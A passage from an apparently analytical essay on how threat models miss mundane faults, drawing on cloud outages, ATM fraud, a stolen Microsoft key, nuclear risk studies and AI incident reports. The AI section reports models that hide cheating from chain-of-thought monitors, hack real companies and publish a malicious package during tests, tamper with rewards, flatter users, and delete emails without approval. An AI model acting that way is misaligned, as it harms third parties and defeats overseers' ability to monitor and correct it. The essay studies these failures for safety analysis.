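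To try the idea out, they wrote a program called Aspirator, which scans code for three simple kinds of bad error handling. They estimate that it would have prevented over 30% of the catastrophic failures. That estimate is biased in the program's favor, because they derived its three rules from some of those same failures. In a better test, Aspirator found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine systems whose developers already used other bug-finding tools.

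Yuan and colleagues draw no conclusion about how common each kind of original fault is, because people who misconfigure a system usually ask for help on a forum instead of filing a bug report. They also point out that their data leaves out errors that the software handled correctly. The 54% therefore applies only to bad error handlers that had already contributed to a serious failure, and is not the chance that a bad handler causes a catastrophe.

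### Whether the largest outages have unusual causes

The figures from Yuan and colleagues suggest that large failures can begin with the same faults as small ones, and differ mainly in whether the last safeguard works. The cloud outages fit this pattern fairly well. Gunawi and colleagues found that nearly every type of cause had produced at least one outage of more than 50 hours, although typical outages lasted from 1.5 to 24 hours, depending on the cause. Outages from power failures and natural disasters tended to last longest, since these events often hit the main system and the backup together.

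Google has studied extreme outages more directly, but it defines an extreme event as a spike in the number of outages, even if all of them are small. *Forecasting Extreme Production Outages in Agile, Big Data and Machine Learning Services* (2025) uses three years of incident records from services with billions of users, and tests which of 55 standard probability distributions best describes the number of outages per day, week or month. Its main finding about causes is that outages of a single type, such as those from experiments or from moving data between systems, often spike more sharply than the total.

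Part of this is arithmetic. Suppose ten types of cause produce outages independently at the same average rate, and the weekly count for each type typically varies by 100% of its average. The total then varies by only about 32%, because quiet weeks for some types partly offset busy weeks for others. So we can't tell from the study whether the worst single outage had an ordinary cause. But the study does give a reason to distrust estimates that assume a steady rate of faults, since they will understate the chance that several related failures happen together and need the same engineers.

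### Outages in machine learning systems

*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) draws on almost 15 years of experience to examine outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines. Such a pipeline continually collects data, trains models on it and deploys them. Most of the outages had little to do with machine learning and more to do with older problems of running software across many machines.

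*Demystifying ML in Production*, a set of slides for engineers by McGlohon, reports that 30% of the outages were inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems. According to McGlohon, the usual causes are updates that nobody checked properly, overloaded servers and unexpected interactions between systems.

These figures probably understate failures of the models themselves. When a pipeline stops, the outage is obvious and somebody writes a report on it, but a model that has learned from bad data keeps answering. According to McGlohon, its predictions get worse and users eventually lose trust, unless a developer happens to notice a drop on a quality dashboard. The pipeline also predates today's chatbots and coding agents, which can do things that a ranking or prediction model cannot.

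Research on outages at language model companies has so far revealed more about their timing than their causes. In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) studied eight services from three providers. They found that ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover, and that failures at both OpenAI and Anthropic followed weekly and monthly cycles. The weekly cycle could reflect heavy use or new releases during the working week, but the pattern alone doesn't establish the cause. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) analysed 11 months of records from Meta, covering four million computing jobs. The largest jobs were the most vulnerable to failure, as one would expect if a problem on any one of a job's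 machines can stop the whole job.

### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare is a company that carries traffic between websites and their visitors, speeding it up and blocking attacks. On 18 November 2025, it had its worst outage since 2019, and many websites were unreachable for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database as part of an effort to make it more secure and reliable. Users already had access to some underlying tables, and the change let them see those tables' descriptions too.

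An automatic query fetched a list of features from this database every few minutes. A feature is a trait of a web request that a machine learning model uses to predict whether a person or a bot sent it. The query looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying which database the table was in. This had always worked because only one set of tables was visible. After the change, the underlying tables were visible too, and the query returned many of the features more than once.

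Cloudflare's system then sent the longer list to every machine in its network. The traffic software on those machines reserved memory for at most 200 features, which must have looked generous because the model used about 60. When the list exceeded that limit, the newer version of the software could not handle the error and crashed.

The numbers in this account aren't quite consistent. Cloudflare says that the file doubled in size, but twice 60 is only 120. Perhaps the number of entries more than tripled, which would fit another passage that describes the query as "more than doubling" the rows. Or perhaps the file already held many more entries than the model used.

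Finding the cause took most of the three hours. Engineers were making the permission change gradually, so whether the query produced a good or a bad file depended on which part of the database ran it. A new file went out every five minutes, and each time the network could recover or fail again. Software errors rarely behave like that, so the engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on entirely separate equipment, then went down by coincidence, which persuaded some of the team that an attacker was targeting both. They stopped the bad files at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Customers then tried to log in all at once and overloaded the control panel for another hour or so.

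The permission change triggered at least two latent faults. A query relied on an unstated assumption, and the software was not prepared to handle exceeding its memory limit. That limit and the rapid distribution of new files were both meant as protection. The limit keeps a module from using too much memory, and rapid distribution lets Cloudflare respond to new kinds of bots within minutes. But rapid distribution also meant that a bad file could reach the whole network before anyone had looked at it.

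A threat model that listed "one of our own files is malformed" would have been enough to suggest a check, even without the details about the database. Cloudflare's first planned repair is to treat the files it generates as cautiously as files from users. The outage is also a clear example of a problem Yuan and colleagues described 11 years earlier, in which software detects an error and then handles it by shutting down.

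The older version of the traffic software kept running with the same file but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots would have turned away many real people. A count of outages might well leave out this failure because the software had not stopped.

Some customers got around the outage by routing their traffic around Cloudflare, which meant losing its protection. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for these companies, including whether staff had set up connections or accounts "just for now" and whether anyone planned to remove them. Any that remained after the outage would be latent faults.

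### Cash machines and the wrong threat model

Security researchers had a version of the argument about stylised threats more than thirty years ago. In 1992, hundreds of customers sued British banks over cash withdrawals that they said they had never made. Anderson advised the customers as an expert and interviewed criminals and former bank staff to learn how thieves robbed cash machines in practice. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) reports that most thieves had not needed the skills of a government code-breaking agency, which the machines' designers had prepared for.

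One make of cash machine paid out ten banknotes to anyone who typed a certain 14-digit test sequence. A bank printed the sequence in its branch manual, and three years later the thefts began. Other thieves stood in queues to watch people enter their PINs, then picked up discarded receipts, on which the bank had printed the full account number, and copied the numbers onto blank cards. A programming error at one small institution gave every customer the same PIN. Nobody noticed for a long time because strict rules for handling PIN letters prevented staff from seeing any PIN but their own.

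Anderson attributes the mistake partly to banks having imported their expertise in codes from the military, along with its emphasis on secrecy. Designers concentrated on what could possibly go wrong instead of what was likely to, and assumed that the banks' own staff would know how to put a secure system together. When Anderson presented some of these results at a 1993 workshop, a senior scientist from the US National Security Agency said that most security failures happen at the level of implementation detail.

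Thieves apparently left even weak bank codes alone because there were easier ways to get the money. Many banks had weak codes, and one network with over 40 member banks disguised its data for five years merely by adding a constant to it. But of the technical weaknesses that Anderson describes, only two had led to losses, and both could equally count as errors in implementation. This evidence counts, though not conclusively, against the objection that thieves avoided the codes because the codes were good, which would mean that the designers had prepared for the right threat and succeeded.

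However, Anderson was working for one side in a lawsuit, and he describes cases without giving a tally. The banks had no tally to give him, because they turned away customers who complained and kept no central record. Criminals can also change their methods. In many countries organised crime ignored cash machines for years, and losses rose sharply once it began targeting them. Anderson cites an estimate that breaking an important type of bank key by trying every possibility would cost about £30,000, which a criminal gang could afford.

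Nearly all of these cases involved both a mundane fault and a thief, so they don't fit neatly into a threat model that sorts dangers into attacks and accidents. The fault does no harm until somebody looks for it, but then its dependence on a rare combination of circumstances no longer offers much protection.

### Attacks in research and in practice

Research on deceiving machine learning models has repeated some of this history. Many published attacks compute gradients, which means they use a model's internals to work out which tiny changes to an input would most affect the output. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simpler tactics. (This is Hyrum Anderson, not the Anderson of the cash machine study.) The group included researchers from universities and companies such as Meta and Norton. Their evidence comes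 partly from three industry case studies, one of which looks at 100 phishing pages built to evade detection.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also reports that there is still no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients against systems that detect network intruders. An outsider usually can't see inside a deployed detector or send it test inputs. Simple changes made blindly require neither kind of access and are much easier to produce than gradient-based ones.

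This argument has two weak points. An attacker who fools a detector leaves little trace, so the lack of known cases is not very strong evidence that there are none. The argument also assumes that the attacker has no access to the model, which is not true of models that anyone can download. Still, it suggests that the number of papers on an attack is a poor measure of how often attackers use it.

Verizon's yearly report on data breaches is the best-known attempt to count what attackers do. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition, which covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, is the first in the report's 19 years in which stolen passwords and other credentials were not the most common way in. Attackers now most often exploit software flaws, which were the starting point of 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's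 *Verizon DBIR*.

A mundane fault, slow repair, probably explains more of this than attackers' sophistication does. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that the researchers blame organisations' failure to keep up with repairs more than attackers' use of AI. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that the average time to fully fix critical flaws rose from 32 days to 43, while the typical organisation had about 50% more of them to fix. In most of these cases, a fix presumably existed but the organisation had not yet installed it.

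Since then, the number of known flaws has grown even faster. By mid-November 2026, the year's total had passed 100,000, more than twice the figure for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and found that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of known flaws, as Clubic reported that month in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. Since that share has held steady, the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, to around 1,400.

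### The stolen Microsoft key

In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the email of about two dozen organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. They had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, a secret that its servers use to confirm that somebody has logged in, and could therefore forge logins. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but it also worked on government ones because Microsoft's email software failed to check which kind of account a key was for.

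That September, Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers got the key. A signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory. The snapshot should have left out keys, but a timing bug let one in. Software that scans for secrets missed it, and staff moved the snapshot from an isolated network to an internet-connected one to investigate the crash. Some time later, the hackers broke into the account of an engineer who had access to the snapshot.

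This sequence of events may not have happened, though it would be an excellent example of an idiosyncratic path. Microsoft called it the most probable route, but said from the start that it no longer had the logs to prove the theft. In March 2024, the company added that it had not found any snapshot containing the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the breach, concluded in its 2024 report that Microsoft did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

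Other parts of the case are better established, including the missing check in the email software. The Board also found that the key dated from 2016 and should have been out of use by 2023. Microsoft had been replacing such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 to avoid repeating a large outage the procedure had caused, and had not yet built an automated way to replace them. The old key stayed in service, and two years later attackers used it to get into the government's email. Both faults are also mundane, and a defender could have corrected either without knowing how a key might leak.

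### Where an investigator stops

Each of these counts depends on a decision about which event was the cause. An investigator could attribute Cloudflare's outage to the permission change, the careless query, the crash, or the decision to send files everywhere without a check. Under Gunawi and colleagues' scheme, it would probably count as both a wrong setting and a bug. Papasian and Underwood might well have classified it as unrelated to machine learning, even though the file existed only to feed a machine learning model.

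Estimates of how often human error causes outages vary widely. In a set of slides titled *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow*, Gupta (2025) gives human error as the leading cause of data centre outages, at 85% "by some estimates", whereas Gunawi and colleagues attribute only 4% of their tags to it. Part of the gap comes from a misreading. The slides cite a 2022 press release from the Uptime Institute, a data centre consultancy, in which 85% is the share of human-error outages where staff ignored procedures or the procedures themselves were flawed. The definition of human error also matters, because people write the bugs and approve the upgrades, so an investigator who keeps asking why will nearly always reach a person.

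Verizon's breach figures also depend on which steps are counted. Stolen or misused credentials were the first step in 13% of breaches, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*, but were involved at some point in 39%, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. A company that set its budget using only the first figure would spend too little on passwords and permissions.

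*Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) observes that public bodies evaluate the reliability of cars but not of cloud services, although cloud failures have stopped public transport and made emergency services unavailable. Anderson made the same complaint about cryptographic systems in 1993, contrasting them with aircraft, where teams from several organisations with different interests investigate crashes. For most outages, the only detailed account comes from the company that had the outage.

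Even a perfect investigation would cover only the failures that happened. A low count may mean that the danger is rare, or that it is common but the safeguards against it are good, so a low count alone doesn't show that a safeguard is safe to remove. When Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack, they were thinking of a recent run of very large ones. None of those attacks had stopped most of the company's traffic, so they would hardly show up in a count of major outages, but the engineers had good reason to think of them first.

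## Case reports from AI developers and users

AI developers have begun to publish accounts of their own failures, much as Cloudflare does for outages. One such account is enough to prove that a failure path exists, but not to estimate how common it is, because developers only write up the failures they notice and choose to disclose. Several of the most informative reports from 2026 concern faults in safeguards, which can go unnoticed for months because the rest of the system keeps working.

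### Training on a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. It works as a safeguard because people and monitoring programs can read it for signs that a model intends to cheat. Developers therefore try not to reward or punish what a model writes there. If training penalises a model for writing that it will fake a test result, the model may stop faking results, or it may continue without mentioning it.

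Google measured this effect in a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's reasoning and did not feed into any production model. The analysis appears in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of cases in which the model cheated without mentioning it rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

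If those signs track the number of cheats, there were 126 cheats by the end for every 100 at the start. Silent cheats would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the model was cheating more. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change.

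Google has threat models for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and presents this analysis in the report's loss of control section. None of those categories describes a developer accidentally training on a model's reasoning, though this mistake could hide the evidence Google needs to assess the risk of loss of control.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says that a technical error let the code that assigns rewards see the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error had already affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic went on to release all three. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the error to several wrong settings in the software that runs the training tasks.

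Anthropic does not know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without being detected. When the models reasoned at length, Mythos Preview succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with about zero for earlier models. The error could have contributed to this increase, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable than the earlier models.

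The AI safety group Redwood Research thinks the error was easy to catch. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests that somebody who knew what to look for would probably have found it by reading 100 random samples of what the reward code received. The arithmetic supports this. With 8% of episodes affected, the chance that at least one of 100 samples shows the leak is

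$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 0.9998$$

But Opus 4.6 also had an earlier, separate leak that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, and the same audit would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. To catch rare leaks, Redwood Research proposes an automatic test that alters only the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes.

The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI later built a program to detect leaks of reasoning into training, ran it over past training, and found some. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that a faulty grader had scored 1.5% of the training attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. The post's praise was reasonable given the public evidence, which was only that OpenAI had not reported a leak.

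OpenAI concluded that the leak was unlikely to have made its models' reasoning much less informative. Redwood Research mostly agrees, but describes how OpenAI's tests could have missed the damage. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. The model might learn to omit such remarks while its overall score for readable reasoning stayed the same. The grader would have marked down only 1.5 attempts in 100,000 (the review has 1.5 in 10,000, apparently a slip), but training runs are now so large that this might be enough to change the model's behavior. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed mentions of misaligned goals or something similarly worrying at perhaps 3%.

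All six pathways in Anthropic's risk update begin with something a model does, such as sabotaging safety research or planting a back door in code, rather than with a staff error. The update says that its threat model does not cover "honest mistakes", which in context probably means mistakes by the model. It discusses the company's own errors elsewhere, as evidence, and concludes that they posed no significant safety risk at current capabilities but showed a standard of rigour that would be too low for more capable models.

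This is a defensible way to organise the document, since leaked reasoning hurts nobody by itself but makes the listed pathways harder to detect. In Kaplan and Garrick's sum, a fault like this raises several of the $p_i$ at once and adds little to $u$, so an analyst who looked only for missing pathways would not find it.

### A test network left open to the internet

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises whose instructions said the model had no internet access. The model did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The instructions also put no limits on where the model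 could look. Both faults had no effect as long as the model stayed inside the exercise.

The trigger was different each time. In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company and attacked it. In another, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application using well-known methods.

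The third path began with a document in the exercise that told new employees to install a software package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Claude Mythos 5 saw that it could publish a malicious package under that name. It needed an account to do so, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found a free email provider it could use. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

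Anthropic had switched off the filters it uses to block hacking in released models, because it wanted to measure what these models could do. Nobody had checked that the network was sealed, and nobody was watching the logs in real time. PyPI's security system removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's systems. Opus 4.7 obtained several hundred rows of the other company's live data and, according to Anthropic's later assessment, also deleted records.

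Anthropic discovered the three incidents only because OpenAI had reported one of its own. That report led Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs, and it found all three within two days. Neither of the two affected organisations that it managed to reach had noticed anything. The search missed some transcripts, in which Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

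Unlike most case reports, this one includes the total number of runs, and the first three incidents took up six of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This rate is not a reliable estimate for AI agents in general, because it comes from one company's tests of models without their usual filters, and the search for incidents is known to have been incomplete.

Anthropic at first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had been told that everything was simulated, but it has since changed its view. Its researchers edited the evidence in the transcript and restarted Mythos 5 from various points. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped unprompted once it identified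 its target as real, but this may have been luck, because it carried on in most reruns. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

So the damage needed both a wrong setting and a reckless model. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the network had been sealed. But checking the network settings would not have prevented two other incidents that summer. Fortune (2026) reports that the OpenAI models were in an isolated environment, but got out through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. And the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access before the model took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's August post. These two incidents count against the view that mundane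 faults are the main problem with such agents, although in all three cases people had decided to run a model with its filters reduced or removed.

The same mistaken belief could also have defeated a second safeguard. Anthropic tested some newer monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's argument that it was in a simulation persuaded them too. This is an unusual common-cause failure, since nothing was technically wrong with the monitors.

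Published threat models cover parts of this path. In the closest of the six pathways in the April risk update, a model copies itself out of the company and operates on its own, which none of these AI models tried to do. Company frameworks cover cyberattacks, but usually those with a malicious user behind them, whereas the attacker here was a model being tested to measure how dangerous it was.

Anthropic had begun a company-wide security drive in April and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, so a lack of effort is a poor explanation for the gap. Anthropic says this work missed tests, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company had not treated a supplier's test network as something that needed securing.

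### Flawed training tasks

Wrong settings in training can also help make a model reckless. Developers train models on many automatically scored tasks, some of which are broken. A task may be impossible to complete honestly, or its scoring program may accept a fake answer. Either flaw has no effect until a model finds that cheating raises its score.

In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward intended for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. By the spring, Anthropic was adding training tasks faster than it could vet them. It froze all changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those then in use for problems that included cheating, broken tasks and wrong settings.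 Anthropic admits that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer.

To see how such tasks affect a model, its researchers trained one on 80 real tasks that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. It also gave advice on making biological weapons in order to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several public Claude models behaved much better.

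The experiment used a higher concentration of flawed tasks than ordinary training, which mixes them with many sound ones. In the tests, another AI system simulated the responses to all the model's actions. Anthropic suspects that flawed tasks contributed to the July incidents but does not claim that they were the only cause. It later investigated Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

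Still, if broken tasks make models more willing to do harm, a threat model can't treat mundane faults and misalignment as separate. The literature does cover the general path, which DeepMind's reviewers would call specification gaming. Anthropic's April update also lists it among the possible sources of misalignment, such as when a model learns to write test answers directly into its code. Neither description includes reviewers letting warnings pass.

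### Faults in released products

Faults in products that people already use tend to come to light sooner, but the company does not always understand them sooner. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September 2025, describes three infrastructure bugs. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had found that some servers occasionally dropped the most probable next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. That exposed a deeper bug in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips. Around the same time, a wrong setting made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents, and a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made this far more common. At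 the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to one model.

Anthropic's quality tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. Three faults produced different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints were hard to reconcile. The harm was several weeks of worse answers, and users noticed it first. People who write threat models for catastrophe have no reason to list a dropped word, but a model with an undetected fault of this kind differs slightly from the one the developer tested for safety.

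OpenAI's April 2025 ChatGPT update had a different kind of latent fault, an imbalance between rewards. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. After the update, ChatGPT began to praise poor ideas and encourage users' doubts and anger. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched anyway. Users complained within days, and the company reversed the update.

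This resembles the first half of Christiano's essay, in which institutions pursue what they can measure. Flattery was a recognized danger. Anthropic lists it in its risk update as a form of misalignment that training could directly reinforce, and OpenAI had already instructed its models not to flatter in its guidelines. But OpenAI had no test for it, and the only warning came from testers who could not quantify the problem.

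The third case is Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code outside the language model. By its account, the update triggered a latent fault when it reactivated obsolete code, which gave Grok old instructions for 16 hours. Those instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts it answered, some of which were extremist. Whatever checks xAI had did not stop the posts, and the public found the problem by reading them.

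That explains when the instructions took effect, but somebody had written them deliberately. A few days earlier, xAI had also separately told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well supported. The incident is therefore a weaker example of a mundane fault than xAI's statement suggests. Risk lists include hateful output, under headings such as discrimination and toxicity, but they do not usually mention old instructions that nobody deleted.

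### Agents with too much access

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described losing control of an agent built with OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model operate a person's accounts. Yue had told the agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was much larger, and the conversation grew too long for the model to process at once. OpenClaw then replaced the earlier part of the conversation with a summary that left out the instruction to wait.

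The agent began deleting emails. Yue sent messages from a phone telling it to stop, but they had no effect, and Yue had to run to the computer it was on. The only safeguard had been a sentence in the conversation, which the agent could discard. Yue saw the problem immediately but, like OpenAI's raters in 2019, had no ready way to stop it.

Weeks later, The Information reported a data exposure inside Meta. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague asked an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer without checking with the colleague first. The answer was wrong, and when the employee followed it, a large amount of company and user data became visible to staff who had no permission to see it. The exposure lasted about two hours. The agent had no special access to the data. The employee did, and trusted the agent's advice, so restricting the agent's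 permissions would not have been enough to prevent the exposure.

Hendrycks and colleagues' category of organisational risks is broad enough to cover both incidents, and "overreliance" in the MIT repository fits the second. But neither category would have led anyone to check what is kept when a program summarises a long conversation. A narrower entry, such as "an instruction the agent depends on is no longer in its context", probably would have, and it applies to any agent that works for a long time.

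### Which faults come to light

The reports vary most in how long the faults lasted. Yue noticed the deletions at once, and the public noticed Grok's fault within hours. The open test network went unnoticed from January to July, and the leak of Claude's reasoning affected three models before Anthropic disclosed it. In the last two cases, the people responsible had seen nothing go wrong. OpenAI found its leaks with a program it had built to look for them, and Anthropic found its incidents after a competitor's announcement prompted it to search.

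Silent faults in safeguards are therefore probably underrepresented in the public record, by an unknown amount. The record also mostly covers companies that publish. Anthropic appears often here largely because it has written so much about its own mistakes, which does not show that it makes more of them than a company that has published nothing.

The opposite mistake is to see a pattern in whatever failures make the news. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. Many people suspected AI or a coordinated attack. The Associated Press reported in "Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes..." (November 2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between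 the outages. Microsoft said its outage had nothing to do with AI.

One of the outages, at the National Security Agency, may still belong among the failure paths. The US director of national intelligence attributed it to urgent patching of software flaws, and AI has lately been finding such flaws in very large numbers. In this path, every AI system does its job, defenders respond as they should, and a hurried patch takes down the computers it was meant to protect. This single case is enough reason to add the path to a threat model. The other outages are not further evidence for it, even though they happened close together.

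## How risk assessments of nuclear power and nuclear warning systems fared

The AI threat models described so far are too new for anyone to compare their probabilities with what happened. Nuclear engineers have been estimating the chance of a reactor accident since the 1950s, and the world's reactors have since run for a combined total of more than 15,000 years. That record is probably the longest test of whether a formal model of a catastrophe gives enough weight to ordinary faults.

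### How the Reactor Safety Study worked

Early estimates were close to guesses. A US government study in 1957 found that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts about the probability and settled on about one in a million per reactor-year, while admitting that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

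The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400 after its report number, tried to calculate the probability of a meltdown. Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission led the project for three years, and the newly created Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the final version. There had been hardly any meltdowns, so the team calculated this probability from the failures of smaller parts.

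They used two kinds of diagram, which the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) explains. An event tree starts with one initiating event, such as a leaking pipe or a loss of power from the grid, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree runs the other way, from the failure of one safety system back to the broken pumps, closed valves and human mistakes that could cause it. Engineers do have statistics on pumps and valves. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event tree, and the analyst adds up every sequence that ends in core damage, meaning damage to the fuel bad enough to endanger the public if the radioactive material escaped:

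$$F = \sum_i f_i \prod_j q_{ij}$$

$F$, the core damage frequency, is the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor-year. $f_i$ is how often the initiating event of sequence $i$ occurs, and $q_{ij}$ is the probability that safeguard $j$ fails in that sequence, given what has already gone wrong. The equation is the sum over listed paths in Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk, with each path broken into steps.

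The probability of each failure has to be estimated given what has already gone wrong, because failures can share a cause. Suppose that a leak occurs once in 1,000 reactor-years and that either of two pumps could keep the fuel covered. Each pump fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, and this sequence damages the core once in 10 million reactor-years. If both pumps also depend on a cable that fails one time in 1,000, the sequence damages the core roughly once in 900,000 reactor-years. An analyst who forgets the cable therefore underestimates the risk by a factor of 11.

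WASH-1400 estimated one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years. Its formal calculation also shifted attention from a stylised worst case to mundane faults. Regulators had concentrated on a prescribed set of accidents, above all the sudden break of the largest cooling pipe. WASH-1400 found that small leaks and routine disturbances contributed more to the risk because they happen more often. Human error, such as leaving a valve in the wrong position after maintenance, was also a large contributor.

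According to the NRC's own history of WASH-1400, limited data made the study's calculations uncertain, but the executive summary presented the low probabilities with an assurance that hid this. Some officials had wanted the study to prove that reactors were safe. After strong criticism, the NRC set up an outside review in 1977. *TMI-2 Reports Summary* reproduces the reviewers' conclusion that WASH-1400 still gave the most complete picture of accident probabilities then available, and that its method was the best one wherever adequate data existed.

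### A candle at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, between the draft and final versions of WASH-1400, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were plugging air leaks with foam rubber. They checked each seal by holding a candle near it to see whether the flame moved. According to CCNR, a Canadian group critical of nuclear power, one worker held the candle too close and the foam caught fire.

The fire began in the room below the control room, where cables for two reactors ran together. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) explains that it disabled all of the first reactor's emergency core cooling and most of the second's. The plant had two separate sets of safety equipment in case one failed, but the fire damaged the cables of both. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the operators lowered the pressure in the first reactor so that a pump meant for another job could supply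 it with water. The fuel stayed covered and neither core was damaged.

The final version of WASH-1400 included only a cursory analysis of the Browns Ferry fire, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016). The study's leaders knew about the fire. One of them, Levine, was also a member of the NRC group that wrote *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976). But they lacked a detailed way to model a fire, which later studies of the Zion and Indian Point plants supplied.

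No analyst would have listed the candle that started the fire, but the general category "a fire where the cables of both safety systems run together" is enough to identify the right safeguard, which is to separate the cables. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, estimate the total cost of the fire at $32 billion to $54 billion in 2017 dollars, nearly all of it for refitting other plants.

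Analysts have also found missing failure paths without waiting for an accident. Early models mostly assumed that the reactor was running at full power. A French study published around 1990 showed that the core damage frequency could sometimes be comparable when a reactor was shut down or running at low power. The NRC then commissioned similar studies of two American plants.

### Three Mile Island and the listed path

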